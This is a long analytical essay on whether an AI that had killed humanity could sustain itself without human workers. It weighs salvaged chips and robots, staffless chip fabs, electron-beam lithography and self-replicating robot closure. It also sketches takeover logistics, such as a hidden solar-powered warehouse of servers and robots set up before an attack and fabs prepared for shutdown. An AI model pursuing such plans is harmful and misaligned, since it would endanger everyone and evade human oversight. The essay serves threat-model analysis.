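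The critic also expected less efficient systems to arrive first. The critic thought that by the time a superintelligence could run on home computers, people would already have lost control, or the AI would have turned out to share their goals. If so, the first AI able to kill everyone might need a large data center, and the collapse of the power grid would be as dangerous to it as the self-defeat argument claims.

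The AI would also need robots capable of doing the work. Byrnes noted that students have built remotely operated robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, even without fingers. People were controlling those robots, so the demonstrations suggest that the hardware can do household jobs if an AI learns to control it as well as people do. Taking apart a server rack in a dark building with locked doors is harder than those jobs.

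Jurkovic was much less optimistic. He wrote that if he were uploaded to any computer he liked, with everyone dead and 10,000 of the world's existing robots under his control, he would still find it hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make more GPUs. Gwern asked why tens of thousands of robots should all break beyond repair within a few years. He added that making GPUs might not be urgent for centuries, because the AI would have all the world's existing ones. His argument about GPUs is persuasive, but his argument about survival depends on whether any of the robots can repair the others, and most existing robots are factory arms bolted to the floor.

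An AI with only two robots would have little margin for breakdowns. In a separate discussion, one participant objected that wear on the first robot would end such a project before it could grow. Someone replied that a single robot would probably fail, and asked what the smallest workable number was. Suppose each robot breaks down about once a month and a working robot needs a day to repair a broken one. With two robots, both would be broken at once after about 16 months on average, leaving none to make repairs. With three, the average time until all were broken would be about 14 years. The breakdown and repair times are invented, and a fire or flood could destroy every robot at one site, but the example suggests that the AI should collect a few more robots before it does anything else. It is harder to say whether it could then build new ones.

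Even if salvage worked as well as Byrnes hopes, the AI would not be self-sufficient in the sense that Cotra and Lee discussed, because its population could grow only until it ran out of working chips to collect. But the fourth premise would no longer hold in its simple form, because the AI would have decades to replace human workers instead of days or weeks.

To keep running for those decades, the AI would need a working site before the grid failed, because an AI in an ordinary data center could not start looking for solar panels after losing power. Someone would have to install the panels, batteries, servers and robots, and copy the AI onto the servers, while people were still alive. A rented warehouse with rooftop solar panels and a few robots inside would be much less conspicuous than the practice runs that Heninger expected people to notice.

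## Whether chips could be made without human workers

An AI relying on salvaged equipment would eventually run out of working chips. The newest chip plants run around the clock with few people on the production floor, but many of their workers are employed to deal with machines that stop, drift out of calibration or need parts. An AI that took over a plant would need another way to do that work.

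### How a plant makes a chip

Chipmaking starts with a polished wafer of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimeters across. A wafer maker melts silicon in a quartz crucible, pulls a single large crystal out of the melt and saws it into slices. The fab then builds transistors and wiring on each slice, layer by layer. A typical layer goes through these steps:

1. Deposition: a machine covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or another material.
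2. Coating: another machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the film.
3. Lithography: a scanner projects a circuit pattern onto the resist. The pattern comes from a photomask, a template that carries the fine lines of the circuit.
4. Developing: a chemical washes away part of the resist and leaves the pattern behind.
5. Etching: plasma or acid removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it.
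6. Cleaning and inspection: machines strip the remaining resist, wash the wafer and look for particles and misaligned patterns.

Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the wafer flat for the next layer. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, and a mistake in one layer can ruin all the layers beneath it. Song Yong-ho, who heads the AI center of Samsung's chip division, said in March 2026 that thousands of steps have to fit together precisely, according to Asia Business Daily's *삼성, 휴머노이드 투입한 '자율형 팹' 선언…"로봇이 장비 점검* (2026).

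Machines then test the finished chips, saw the wafer apart and mount the working chips in packages that connect them to a circuit board. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and mounted beside the processor. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make this memory (Gioino, 2026, *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants*). An AI would therefore need a processor plant, a memory plant and a packaging plant to make complete GPUs.

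### What the machines do and what people do

In a modern fab, wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes on overhead rails, and software decides where each box goes next. Older plants have much less of this automation. The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics plans to put more than 100 humanoid robots into its plants over the next few years, and its demonstration video showed one loading a box of wafers into a machine. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* judged this far less automated than the latest plants in Taiwan, Korea and the United States, which were designed from the start to move wafers without people.

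Repairs are harder to automate. Residue builds up inside etching chambers and pumps wear out, so someone has to open the machine, replace parts, clean it and check that it still gives the same result. At Samsung, engineers and contractors do this work. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* reports that the company's chip division set up a robotics team in September 2026, and that this maintenance will probably be its first job. The team was still deciding where robots should travel and how to store parts for them. Because components sit in different places on different machines, Samsung also has to standardize its repair procedures before a robot can follow them. The equipment maker Lam Research launched a maintenance robot, Dextro, in 2024 that installs and cleans parts that wear out.

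People also tune the process to raise the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Samsung's yield on its newest generation of processors was reportedly near 55 percent in the summer of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, even with a full staff looking for the causes of defects. A simple formula for yield is Y = e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If the 55 percent came from a chip of one square centimeter, D would be about 0.6, and fewer than 1 percent of eight-square-centimeter GPUs from the same line would have no fatal defects. GPU makers can switch off a chip's faulty sections and still sell it, but a plant that nobody tuned might produce very few usable chips.

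Robots already do some of the inspections in chip factories. Since April 2026, two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have made more than 90,000 inspections at the Singapore plants of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, with a 99 percent success rate, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). If that rate applies to single inspections, about 900 failed, or roughly four a day. Faults that an inspection finds, such as a leaking pump, must also still be repaired. GlobalFoundries plans to start testing Atlas, a humanoid robot, in early 2027, but the two companies have not yet worked out which tasks it could do.

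In his conversation with Cotra, Lee predicted that companies would usually automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a simple machine with a human helper costs less than a machine that can do everything. An AI that had killed everyone would need another way to do the remaining 1 to 5 percent.

### Plans for plants without staff

In February 2026, Samsung announced that it would turn all of its manufacturing, not only its chip plants, into "AI-driven factories" by 2030 (Samsung, 2026). The announcement covers humanoid and specialized robots for running production lines and moving materials, but an AI-driven factory can still employ people. The goal of plants with no staff comes from press reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*. After Samsung's 2026 pay dispute with its union, Saleem's *Samsung Bets On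 Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* connected the same goal to a new system for sharing data from the production process. According to TecnoAndroid's *Samsung prepara i robot per le fabbriche di chip entro il 2028*, Samsung also wants driverless vehicles, mobile robots and robotic arms to do both production and maintenance in its chip plants by 2028.

These are all plans. The video that accompanied Song's talk showed a wheeled robot bringing a part to a humanoid robot, which then checked a faulty machine. Song said the system could cut the time needed to restore production to about a third. However, Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (November 2026) found no figures on how long Samsung's robots take over each task or how often a person has to step in. The frequency of human intervention is the more important figure for judging whether a plant could keep running without its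 staff.

### What happened when workers left

Samsung had a small test of a sudden loss of workers on the night of April 23, 2026, when many skipped one eight-hour shift after a rally over pay. According to CNA's *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*, the union said that output fell by 58 percent on the foundry lines, which make chips designed by other companies, and by 18 percent on the memory lines. Samsung declined to comment. The losses on individual lines ranged from 3 to 74 percent. Segye Ilbo's *삼성 노조 “결의대회 하루 만에 파운드리 생산 58% 급감* attributed the foundry's larger drop to its wider range of products, which leaves more of the work to skilled staff. The foundry figure is more relevant here because AI processors mostly come from foundries.

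The union had an interest in reporting a large drop. According to All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung*, the union's figures count transfers of wafers rather than finished chips. A one-night drop in transfers could mean only that the wafers were moved the next morning. It is also unclear how many people stayed at work, so the figures can't show how far output would fall if everybody left.

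The union then called an 18-day strike to begin on May 21. Samsung started winding down production beforehand, because stopping a line partway through the process can ruin wafers that cost $20,000 each, by Gioino's figure. According to The Financial News (2026), it cut the supply of new wafers to some lines by about 30 percent and put lithography, etching and cleaning machines on standby. In Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike*, an analyst estimated that once workers returned, the lines would need another two to three weeks to restart and stabilize.

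Some forecasters expected the strike to cause a near-total shutdown, but analysts in TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) considered that highly unlikely. They argued that strikers would have to coordinate across sites, shifts and jobs, and that safety law limits what a union can do in a plant full of toxic gases. Neither obstacle would protect production if the workers were dead. Business Standard's *Samsung reaches tentative labour union deal, averting crippling strike* reports that the union reached a tentative deal with Samsung and suspended the strike, so the effect of an 18-day strike remains unknown.

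The dispute produced an estimate of how many people it takes to protect idle or slowed plants. Samsung told the unions it needed 7,087 people a day for safety duties and to prevent damage to equipment and wafers, including 2,454 in memory and 1,109 in the foundry, according to The Financial News's *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026). A court had ruled that systems for disaster prevention, exhaust and wastewater must keep running, as SemiMedia's *South Korean court limits Samsung Electronics union strike over chip operations* (2026) reported. The union said the court had accepted its argument for a smaller number, according to Asia Business Daily. Samsung had reason to ask for many workers and the union for few, but even half of Samsung's figure would be about 3,500 people a day.

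An AI planning an attack could prepare a chip plant for a stable shutdown, as Samsung did in Austin, Texas, before a winter storm cut its plant's power in February 2021. Restarting the plant would still be slow. Samsung's took more than a month to return to normal, even though its staff and suppliers were all available.

In October 2022, new US rules barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, and American equipment makers withdrew engineers from plants such as those of the memory maker YMTC. Production continued, and by August 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. But the plants still had their own experienced engineers, and Japanese and European firms kept servicing many of their machines.

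In 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025, saying that too few workers there had the skills to install the new machines, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. Production began around the end of 2024, and an executive reportedly said that early yields were slightly better than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC was able to transfer its know-how to a new site within a few years, but it relied on experienced technicians to do so, and none would be left after an attack that killed everyone.

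### Supplies from outside the plant

A fully automatic fab would still stop when its supplies ran out. A large one draws about 100 megawatts and can use 9 million gallons of water a day, according to the industry association SEMI. Supplying that much power would take about 1.4 million rooftop solar panels averaging 70 watts each, compared with 14 for a single salvaged GPU. The fab also has to purify the water far beyond drinking quality, using filters and resins that wear out.

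The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. To make it, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and mirrors direct the light onto the wafer. The tin gradually dirties the nearest mirror, and ASML's service engineers have to deal with that and with failures in thousands of other parts. When a newer model replaces a machine, other suppliers have to change their products too. ASML's next generation needs improved photoresists and different masks and inspection tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029* (2026).

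An AI could store spare GPUs for decades, but photoresist typically goes bad within months to about a year, even in cold storage. To keep making chips, the AI would have to make fresh resist, which means running a specialized chemical plant and the plants that supply it.

Materials that last longer give a fab more time. Ukrainian companies supplied about half of the purified neon for the lasers in older lithography machines until the Russian invasion of 2022 shut them down. In September 2024, a hurricane closed the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which produce most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles that wafer makers use. Chip production continued both times because companies had stocks, and people soon found other neon suppliers and reopened the mines. Stocks would also give an AI some time, but it would then have to restore the supplies itself.

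### Learning work that nobody wrote down

Lee asked Cotra to imagine that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because so much of the knowledge is tacit.

Cotra answered that companies will already have trained AI systems to do this work, because automating skilled jobs is profitable. They will have used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward for good results. She also said an AI might become so good at learning in general that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve through experiments. She expects AI to get much better in both ways within ten years.

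Lee wasn't sure that automating the workers would be so profitable. It would save their salaries, but he doubted that it would make the fab run dramatically faster. Collier, the moderator, pointed out that a shortage of trained workers limits chipmaking in the United States. Cotra added that TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips, so the profit would come from building more fabs. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the main obstacle was the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese expertise. If he is right, chipmakers have a strong reason to record that expertise, which makes Cotra's first answer more plausible.

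Samsung's robotics team is doing some of that recording as it standardizes repair procedures and collects data on them. This work supports Cotra's view of where the industry is heading, but also Lee's view of how fast it is moving, because Samsung was still at an early stage in September 2026 and every type of machine needs its own procedure.

Collier doubted that anyone would have the same incentive to train AI on the many small jobs further up the production chain. A company might earn billions by automating TSMC's engineers but very little by automating a firm that mixes one ingredient of photoresist. Without general-purpose robots to do such jobs, an AI could know everything about etching machines and still have no photoresist. Cotra expects these robots to take over the jobs, much as language models learned to write essays and answer history questions without separate training for each.

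Learning by trial takes time even for a very intelligent system. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced fab, so an AI that waited for finished chips before each adjustment would get about four rounds a year. It could learn faster by testing single steps, which takes days, and by running many experiments in parallel, as engineers do now. But each failed experiment uses up materials, and a serious mistake could wreck a machine that the AI couldn't replace.

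Even if Lee is right that this would take decades, an AI that had secured its own power supply might survive. At the failure rates considered earlier, 15 to 54 percent of its salvaged chips would still work after 20 years. However, Lee assumed billions of people and a working economy, and a small group of robots might take much longer.

### A slower chip industry built on electron beams

An AI might not have to restart today's fabs. Byrnes, whose imagined AI begins with one chip and two robots, argued that a minimal semiconductor industry would be much simpler than the present one, which companies have optimized for cost. He suggested electron-beam lithography, which he said has better resolution than EUV and is "a zillion times easier to build". The machines are very slow, and he wrote that people would never pay for square kilometers of warehouses holding millions of them, but that an AI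 rebuilding from scratch might build them.

An electron-beam machine works much like an electron microscope. Inside a vacuum chamber, magnetic lenses focus electrons into a spot a few nanometers wide, and a computer steers the spot across the resist to draw the pattern. The machine needs no photomask, tin droplets or EUV mirrors. Byrnes is right about the resolution. Laboratories have drawn lines narrower than 10 nanometers this way, while most EUV machines in use print lines of about 13 nanometers in one exposure. The chip industry already uses electron beams to make its photomasks.

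The slowness comes from drawing one spot at a time, whereas a scanner projects a whole section of the pattern at once. The writing time is

t = D × A / I

where D is the electric charge the resist needs per unit of area, A is the area to expose and I is the current in the beam. A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of 707 square centimeters. Suppose that the pattern covers half of it and that the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter, a plausible value for fine work. ASML's recent EUV machines can expose about 200 wafers an hour. For the last column below, assume a GPU of eight square centimeters with 60 patterned layers, all written by one machine that never stops.

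| Beam current | Time to write one layer on one wafer | Machines needed to match one EUV scanner | GPU processors per machine per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanoampere | 409 days | 2 million | 1.3 |
| 10 nanoamperes | 41 days | 200,000 | 13 |
| 100 nanoamperes | 4 days | 20,000 | 130 |

Moving and aligning the wafer would add to these writing times. The strongest current isn't suitable for every layer, because electrons repel one another, so a crowded beam makes a blurrier spot. Using less charge per unit of area would save time, but the assumed dose already puts only about 600 electrons on a square 10 nanometers wide. With far fewer, random variation would leave gaps and rough edges in the pattern.

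A million electron-beam machines at 10 nanoamperes would do the work of five EUV scanners, so Byrnes's warehouses would produce much less than the present industry. But an AI that only needed to replace worn-out chips would need very few machines. The AI in the earlier storage example ran 1,000 chips and lost about 90 a year. At 10 nanoamperes, seven machines could write 90 working processors a year if every processor worked, or 70 machines if only one in ten did. The memory beside a modern GPU contains several times as much silicon as the processor, so the AI would need several times as many machines or a good supply of salvaged memory. It might not have to build all the machines, since universities and mask makers already own some.

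Making enough chips for growth would be much harder. Producing a million GPU processors a year with single-beam machines, at a beam current of 10 nanoamperes, would take about 77,000 machines if every chip worked, or 770,000 if one in ten did. Machines with many beams are faster but harder to build. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing one with tens of thousands of beams, meant to process about one wafer an hour, and went bankrupt in 2018.

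Electron beams also replace only lithography. The AI would still need pure silicon and resist, and it would still have to deposit and etch layers, clean wafers and find defects. Working slowly on a few small wafers would make some of this easier. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, finished a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, but he used secondhand equipment and factory-made materials. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors. Byrnes's plan therefore deals better with the need for EUV machines than with the other requirements of chipmaking. Each electron-beam machine would also need vacuum pumps, a high-voltage supply, a control computer and a table that moves with nanometer precision, and robots would have to make or find those parts.

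## The smallest robot industry that could sustain itself

Every machine in a chip plant contains parts that other machines make, and those machines need parts too. An AI without human workers would have to produce all of these parts, salvage them from what people left behind, or do without them. Closure is the share of an industrial system's parts and materials that the system can produce itself. A system with 100 percent closure can copy itself from raw materials and energy alone. A system with less needs a supplier or a store of parts, and it stops growing when the supply runs out.

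### Why the last few percent are the hardest

Much of the research on closure comes from plans for factories on the Moon, because anything a lunar factory can make for itself doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on a 1980 NASA summer study, describe the basic test. To copy itself fully, a factory must be able to make every part of itself and its machines, down to the last screw. It must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

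To make a missing part, a factory usually needs another machine, which may contain parts that the factory can't make either. Freitas and Zachary point out that this chain ends only if each kind of part adds, on average, fewer than one new kind. If a design starts with 1,000 kinds of parts and each kind adds m new kinds, the total is 1,000/(1 − m). That is 2,000 kinds if m is 0.5, but 100,000 if m is 0.99. A bolt adds almost nothing new because the factory already has steel and lathes, but a chip adds photoresist, ultrapure gases and lithography machines that the factory wouldn't otherwise need.

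Designers of space factories therefore tended to leave such parts out. Earlier studies had concluded that particular factories could reach 90 to 96 percent closure. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Raw materials follow a similar pattern. Freitas and Zachary calculated that a lunar factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil to get more than 90 percent of the materials for each kilogram of new machinery. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 kilograms for one that used the same 84 elements as American industry. An AI could get materials more easily on Earth, where ores are much richer than lunar soil and abandoned cities contain plenty of refined steel and copper. Making parts such as ball bearings from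 that steel would be harder than finding it.

Real machines have achieved much less. RepRap is a 3D printer whose designers wanted it to print its own parts. According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), the first version could print half of its plastic parts but none of its metal parts or electronics. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), Borgue and Hein design a small spacecraft that they think could copy 70 percent of its mass with current or near-term technology. The first probe would carry the microchips for its copies, because the printers that can make electronics weigh more than the whole probe.

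Measuring closure by mass makes a system look more independent than it is. A 60-kilogram robot that can make everything except 60 grams of chips is 99.9 percent closed by mass, but without the chips its copies can't move. Space engineers accept this gap because light parts are cheap to launch. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) describes the usual plan of making the heavy structural parts on site and sending computers, lasers and some chemicals from Earth. If humanity were dead, there would be no people left to supply them.

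### How far a store of parts would go

An AI could use salvaged parts as its vitamins. Suppose that robots can make a share c of their own parts, and that the rest comes from a store equivalent to S complete robots. Each new robot uses up only 1 − c of a robot's worth of stored parts, so the robots can build at most

S / (1 − c)

new robots. With a store worth one million robots and 90 percent closure, that is ten million. At the 70 percent of Borgue and Hein's probe it would be 3.3 million, and at 99 percent it would be 100 million. Going from 90 to 99 percent closure therefore helps as much as finding ten times as many parts.

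The AI would reach this maximum only if its store contained nothing but the parts that robots can't make. A million old robots contain enough chips for only a million new ones, however many arms and legs the AI could make. Cars, phones and game consoles could supply many more chips, if the AI could adapt them. Precision gears would be harder to find outside robots and machine tools.

Repairs would also use up the store. Building a million robots at 90 percent closure takes 100,000 robots' worth of stored parts, leaving 900,000 robots' worth. If the robots then had to replace a fifth of their parts every year and could make nine-tenths of the replacements, they would use another 20,000 robots' worth a year, and the store would last 45 years. If the AI had built all ten million robots instead, it would have no spares left, so an AI that only wanted to keep running would do better to stop building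 early.

### How fast robots could multiply

If robots build more robots, and the number of robots doubles every d years, then the number after t years is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number at the start. Growing from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if the doubling time is one year and five years if it is six months.

This assumes that robots never wear out. If they last L years on average and fail at a constant rate, the fleet's growth rate falls by 1/L. The effect is small for durable robots but very large for short-lived ones.

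| Average working life of a robot | Years from 10,000 to 10 million if output alone would double the fleet every year | Years if output alone would double it every six months |
|---|---|---|
| No wear | 10 | 5 |
| 10 years | 12 | 5.4 |
| 5 years | 14 | 5.8 |
| 2 years | 36 | 7.8 |
| 1 year | Never, because the fleet shrinks | 18 |

Repairs can extend a robot's life, but they take time away from building. If robots spend half their working hours fixing one another, the doubling time, before accounting for wear, is twice as long.

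The best-documented estimates of the doubling time come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. For *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He added robots and computers as substitutes for workers and calculated how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. He found that it could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives the fuller calculation, in which the doubling time rises to just over two years if robots and computing are ten times as expensive and factories operate at today's rate. Binder notes that his results agree with other estimates that assume full automation, including the one in *The Industrial Explosion* by Tom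 Davidson and Rose Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought in 2025. His own later estimate, in *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, is four to eight months, because production methods could be changed to suit a robot economy.

Binder's calculation includes wear, but the wear rates come from American industry, where people maintain the machines. The calculation gives a maximum growth rate for an industry that is already complete, and it can't show how small a robot industry could be. Its input-output model treats an economy a thousandth of the size as a thousandth of every industry, all growing at the same rate, but nobody can build a thousandth of a chip plant.

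Binder expects the transition from today's economy to take several years, with robot production rising from almost nothing to tens of millions of units. Human workers would still run the mines and factories during those years. An AI that had already killed them would have to start with the robots it had.

Fast growth would also empty a store of parts quickly. If the number of robots doubles every year, a store ten times as large delays the shortage by only 3.3 years. A growing robot industry would therefore soon need to make its own chips. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same conclusion about the Moon. It predicts that within a few decades even tiny computer chips would become too expensive to launch.

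### Estimates of the minimum size

The 1980 NASA study, published in *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and make another 100 tons of its own components every year. Robots would mine soil and pave the ground, a chemical plant would extract elements from the soil, and other machines would make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary calculated that if all the machines worked together on each new unit, output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years and four billion after 18.

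The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much, and partly because it lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tons for partly self-copying factories and 433 tons for an interstellar probe. They did not calculate it as a minimum, though some of the equipment was already close to the smallest size that would work. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and I have found no later Moon plan that settles it.

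Metzger and colleagues propose a much lighter start. They would land about 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over roughly 20 years and use each generation of machines to build the next. The first machines made there would be cruder than those from Earth, closer to the machinery of the 1700s, but later generations would improve until they reached modern technology. By the end, the industry would weigh 156 tons and include 60 humanoid robots. A faster version starts from 41 tons and ends with up to 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots.

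The plan for a complete industry with only sixty robots relies on a lot of help from Earth. People would steer the early robots by remote control, supply the technical knowledge and ship chips until the fifth generation. The plan also assumes that robots will learn to build lithography machines as easily as human workers do. The authors call their assessment very rough. An AI living off salvage could steer the robots itself and might find chips in abandoned buildings, but it would still need robots as capable as the plan assumes.

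In the 2024 debate on LessWrong, Jurkovic suggested a similarly small starting point of a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. He thought setting this up would not be very hard once AI was more integrated into the economy, but would be quite hard within a year of when he wrote, because there were too few good robots. His list has no mines or chip plants, so it describes a base from which an AI might rebuild industry while relying on salvage.

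The forum participants who discussed starting with a single robot imagined it building a second from old car parts. One of them worried that the first robot would wear out and that each copy would be less reliable and less dexterous than the robot that built it. How serious this is depends on how much ability is lost with each generation. Suppose the first robot can build four working copies before it wears out, and robots in each later generation can each build 20 percent fewer than those in the one before. The seventh generation of copies would have about 150 robots for every original, and later generations would be smaller. With a 5 percent loss, the generations would grow to hundreds of millions of robots for every original before shrinking.

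The decline isn't inevitable either, because machinists have long made tools more accurate than the ones they started with. For example, grinding three rough metal plates against one another in turn makes all three flat. Metzger and colleagues rely on this kind of improvement after their crude second generation. But this work takes skill and good measurements, and a robot made from car parts might not have enough of either.

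Other writers have started from the number of people a technological civilization needs. In 2010 the science fiction author Charles Stross put it between 100 million and one billion, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). The upper figure covers roughly the populations of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. He based the lower figure on specialization. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes his guess that civil aviation alone may need half a million people, and his point that a field with only 500 experts must train 20 new ones every year.

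Quiggin (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, arrived at about 600 million people. He began with 400 million in the United States, more than actually live there, then added 100 million abroad to produce its imports and another 100 million to supply those workers. He was arguing that this number would be enough, so the minimum could be lower.

These figures are for people, and a robot industry might need fewer robots. If half of Stross's 100 million people have jobs and work 2,000 hours a year, about 11 million robots working around the clock at the same speed could do all their work. Many of those jobs, such as those in schools, hospitals and restaurants, would disappear along with the people. An AI could also copy a skill to every robot once one had learned it, so it would not have to train 20 new experts a year. But robots that work slowly or break down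 often would raise the number needed. A few million is a reasonable guess for something like today's industry, and Cotra also spoke of millions of bodies for an AI civilization of reasonable size.

The estimates range from dozens of robots to millions, mainly because the low estimates assume that parts come from somewhere else. A few dozen robots might keep a salvage operation going, but there is no good evidence that so few could run every step from mining to chipmaking.

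### What robots could do in 2026

Robot makers have produced very few humanoids so far. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 in 2025, with output doubling every six months since 2022. If output grew at the same rate before 2022, they had built only about 21,000 in total by the end of 2025. If the trend continues, they would build another 64,000 in 2026. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

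Other robots are far more common. Factories were using about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, and Denain and Rivière put the production of robotic arms at about 570,000 in 2025. Manufacturers also made 81,000 four-legged robots, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. An AI could use some of these machines for transport, inspection or repetitive factory work, but few of them can walk up to a broken pump and replace it.

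Denain and Rivière looked for the parts that would run out first if demand for humanoids suddenly rose. Cameras and batteries are plentiful. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, precision gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducer factories don't need clean rooms, so they could expand production much more easily than chip factories could. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

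Those forecasts assume human engineers and factory workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 people to operate them, not counting workers at suppliers. Using robots to help build robots is not new. Freitas and Zachary described a Japanese plant, due to open in 1980, where Fujitsu FANUC planned to have robots build other robots with about 100 supervisors. A plant like that can be highly automated and still have low closure, because it buys its chips, steel and bearings from outside.

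Hands remain a weak point for robots, which still struggle to pick up fragile things without crushing them. Human hands have many touch sensors and can adjust their grip very precisely. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and that such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. They also cite Physical Intelligence, a company whose robots have done precise work with simple grippers, as evidence that better software can make up for limited hardware.

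Battery life is short too. Unitree advertises about two hours for its G1, a child-sized humanoid that Binder says costs around $13,500. An AI could get around this with spare batteries or a power cable. Breakdowns are a bigger problem, and manufacturers rarely publish how often their robots fail. To illustrate the problem, Lee described a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, but he did not cite a measurement.

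A robot fleet can survive frequent breakdowns if repairs are quick. Suppose each robot breaks down after a week of work and another robot needs a day to fix it. The fleet then has about three-quarters of its time left for other work. That share falls to 40 percent if a repair takes three days, and to zero if it takes seven. Even with one-day repairs, 10,000 robots would break down more than 450,000 times a year, and many of those repairs would require a new motor, gear or sensor.

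### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five. Lee's median forecast is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening. They differ partly because Cotra's forecast allows for AI systems that skip humanoid robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines.

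Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's future cognitive abilities than about what robots will be able to do. Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expected it to lack the bodies. Cotra suspects that poor software is the main reason humanoid robots aren't very useful today, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. He compared the problem to building a mechanical bird. Airplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody can make a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A human finger also heals after a cut, which steel and plastic can't do.

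Binder agrees with Cotra that hardware isn't the main obstacle. He notes that people have used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures, perform surgery and, since the late 1940s, handle radioactive material. Amputees farm and weld with a simple two-part hook that has no sense of touch. These examples show how much a skilled operator can do with limited hardware. But people chose the tasks and maintained the machines, so the examples don't answer Lee's concern about repair costs.

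Lee considers repair a separate problem from mass production. He agreed with Cotra that once production of a good robot starts doubling, its cost falls fairly predictably. But a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would still not be worth buying. Lee expects that going from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million to one billion cheap, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years. Growing from about 20,000 robots to 100 million takes about 12 doublings, so his timetable implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months. Denain and Rivière suggest a similar 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robots after a surge in demand. Lee's pace is therefore not unusually slow, and much of his disagreement with Cotra is about when the prototype will exist.

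Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last 1 percent of tasks, which Lee expects firms to leave to people and Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over. Lee pointed out that Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

Binder thinks that a few leftover tasks would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labor. The stockpile formula gives the same result with people as the vitamin part, because 1/(1 − c) is 20 at 95 percent closure. But if all the people died, nobody would be left to do the twentieth task, and anything that depended on it would stop. An economy could therefore be growing very fast and still be far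 from self-sufficient, especially if firms saw no profit in automating the last few jobs.

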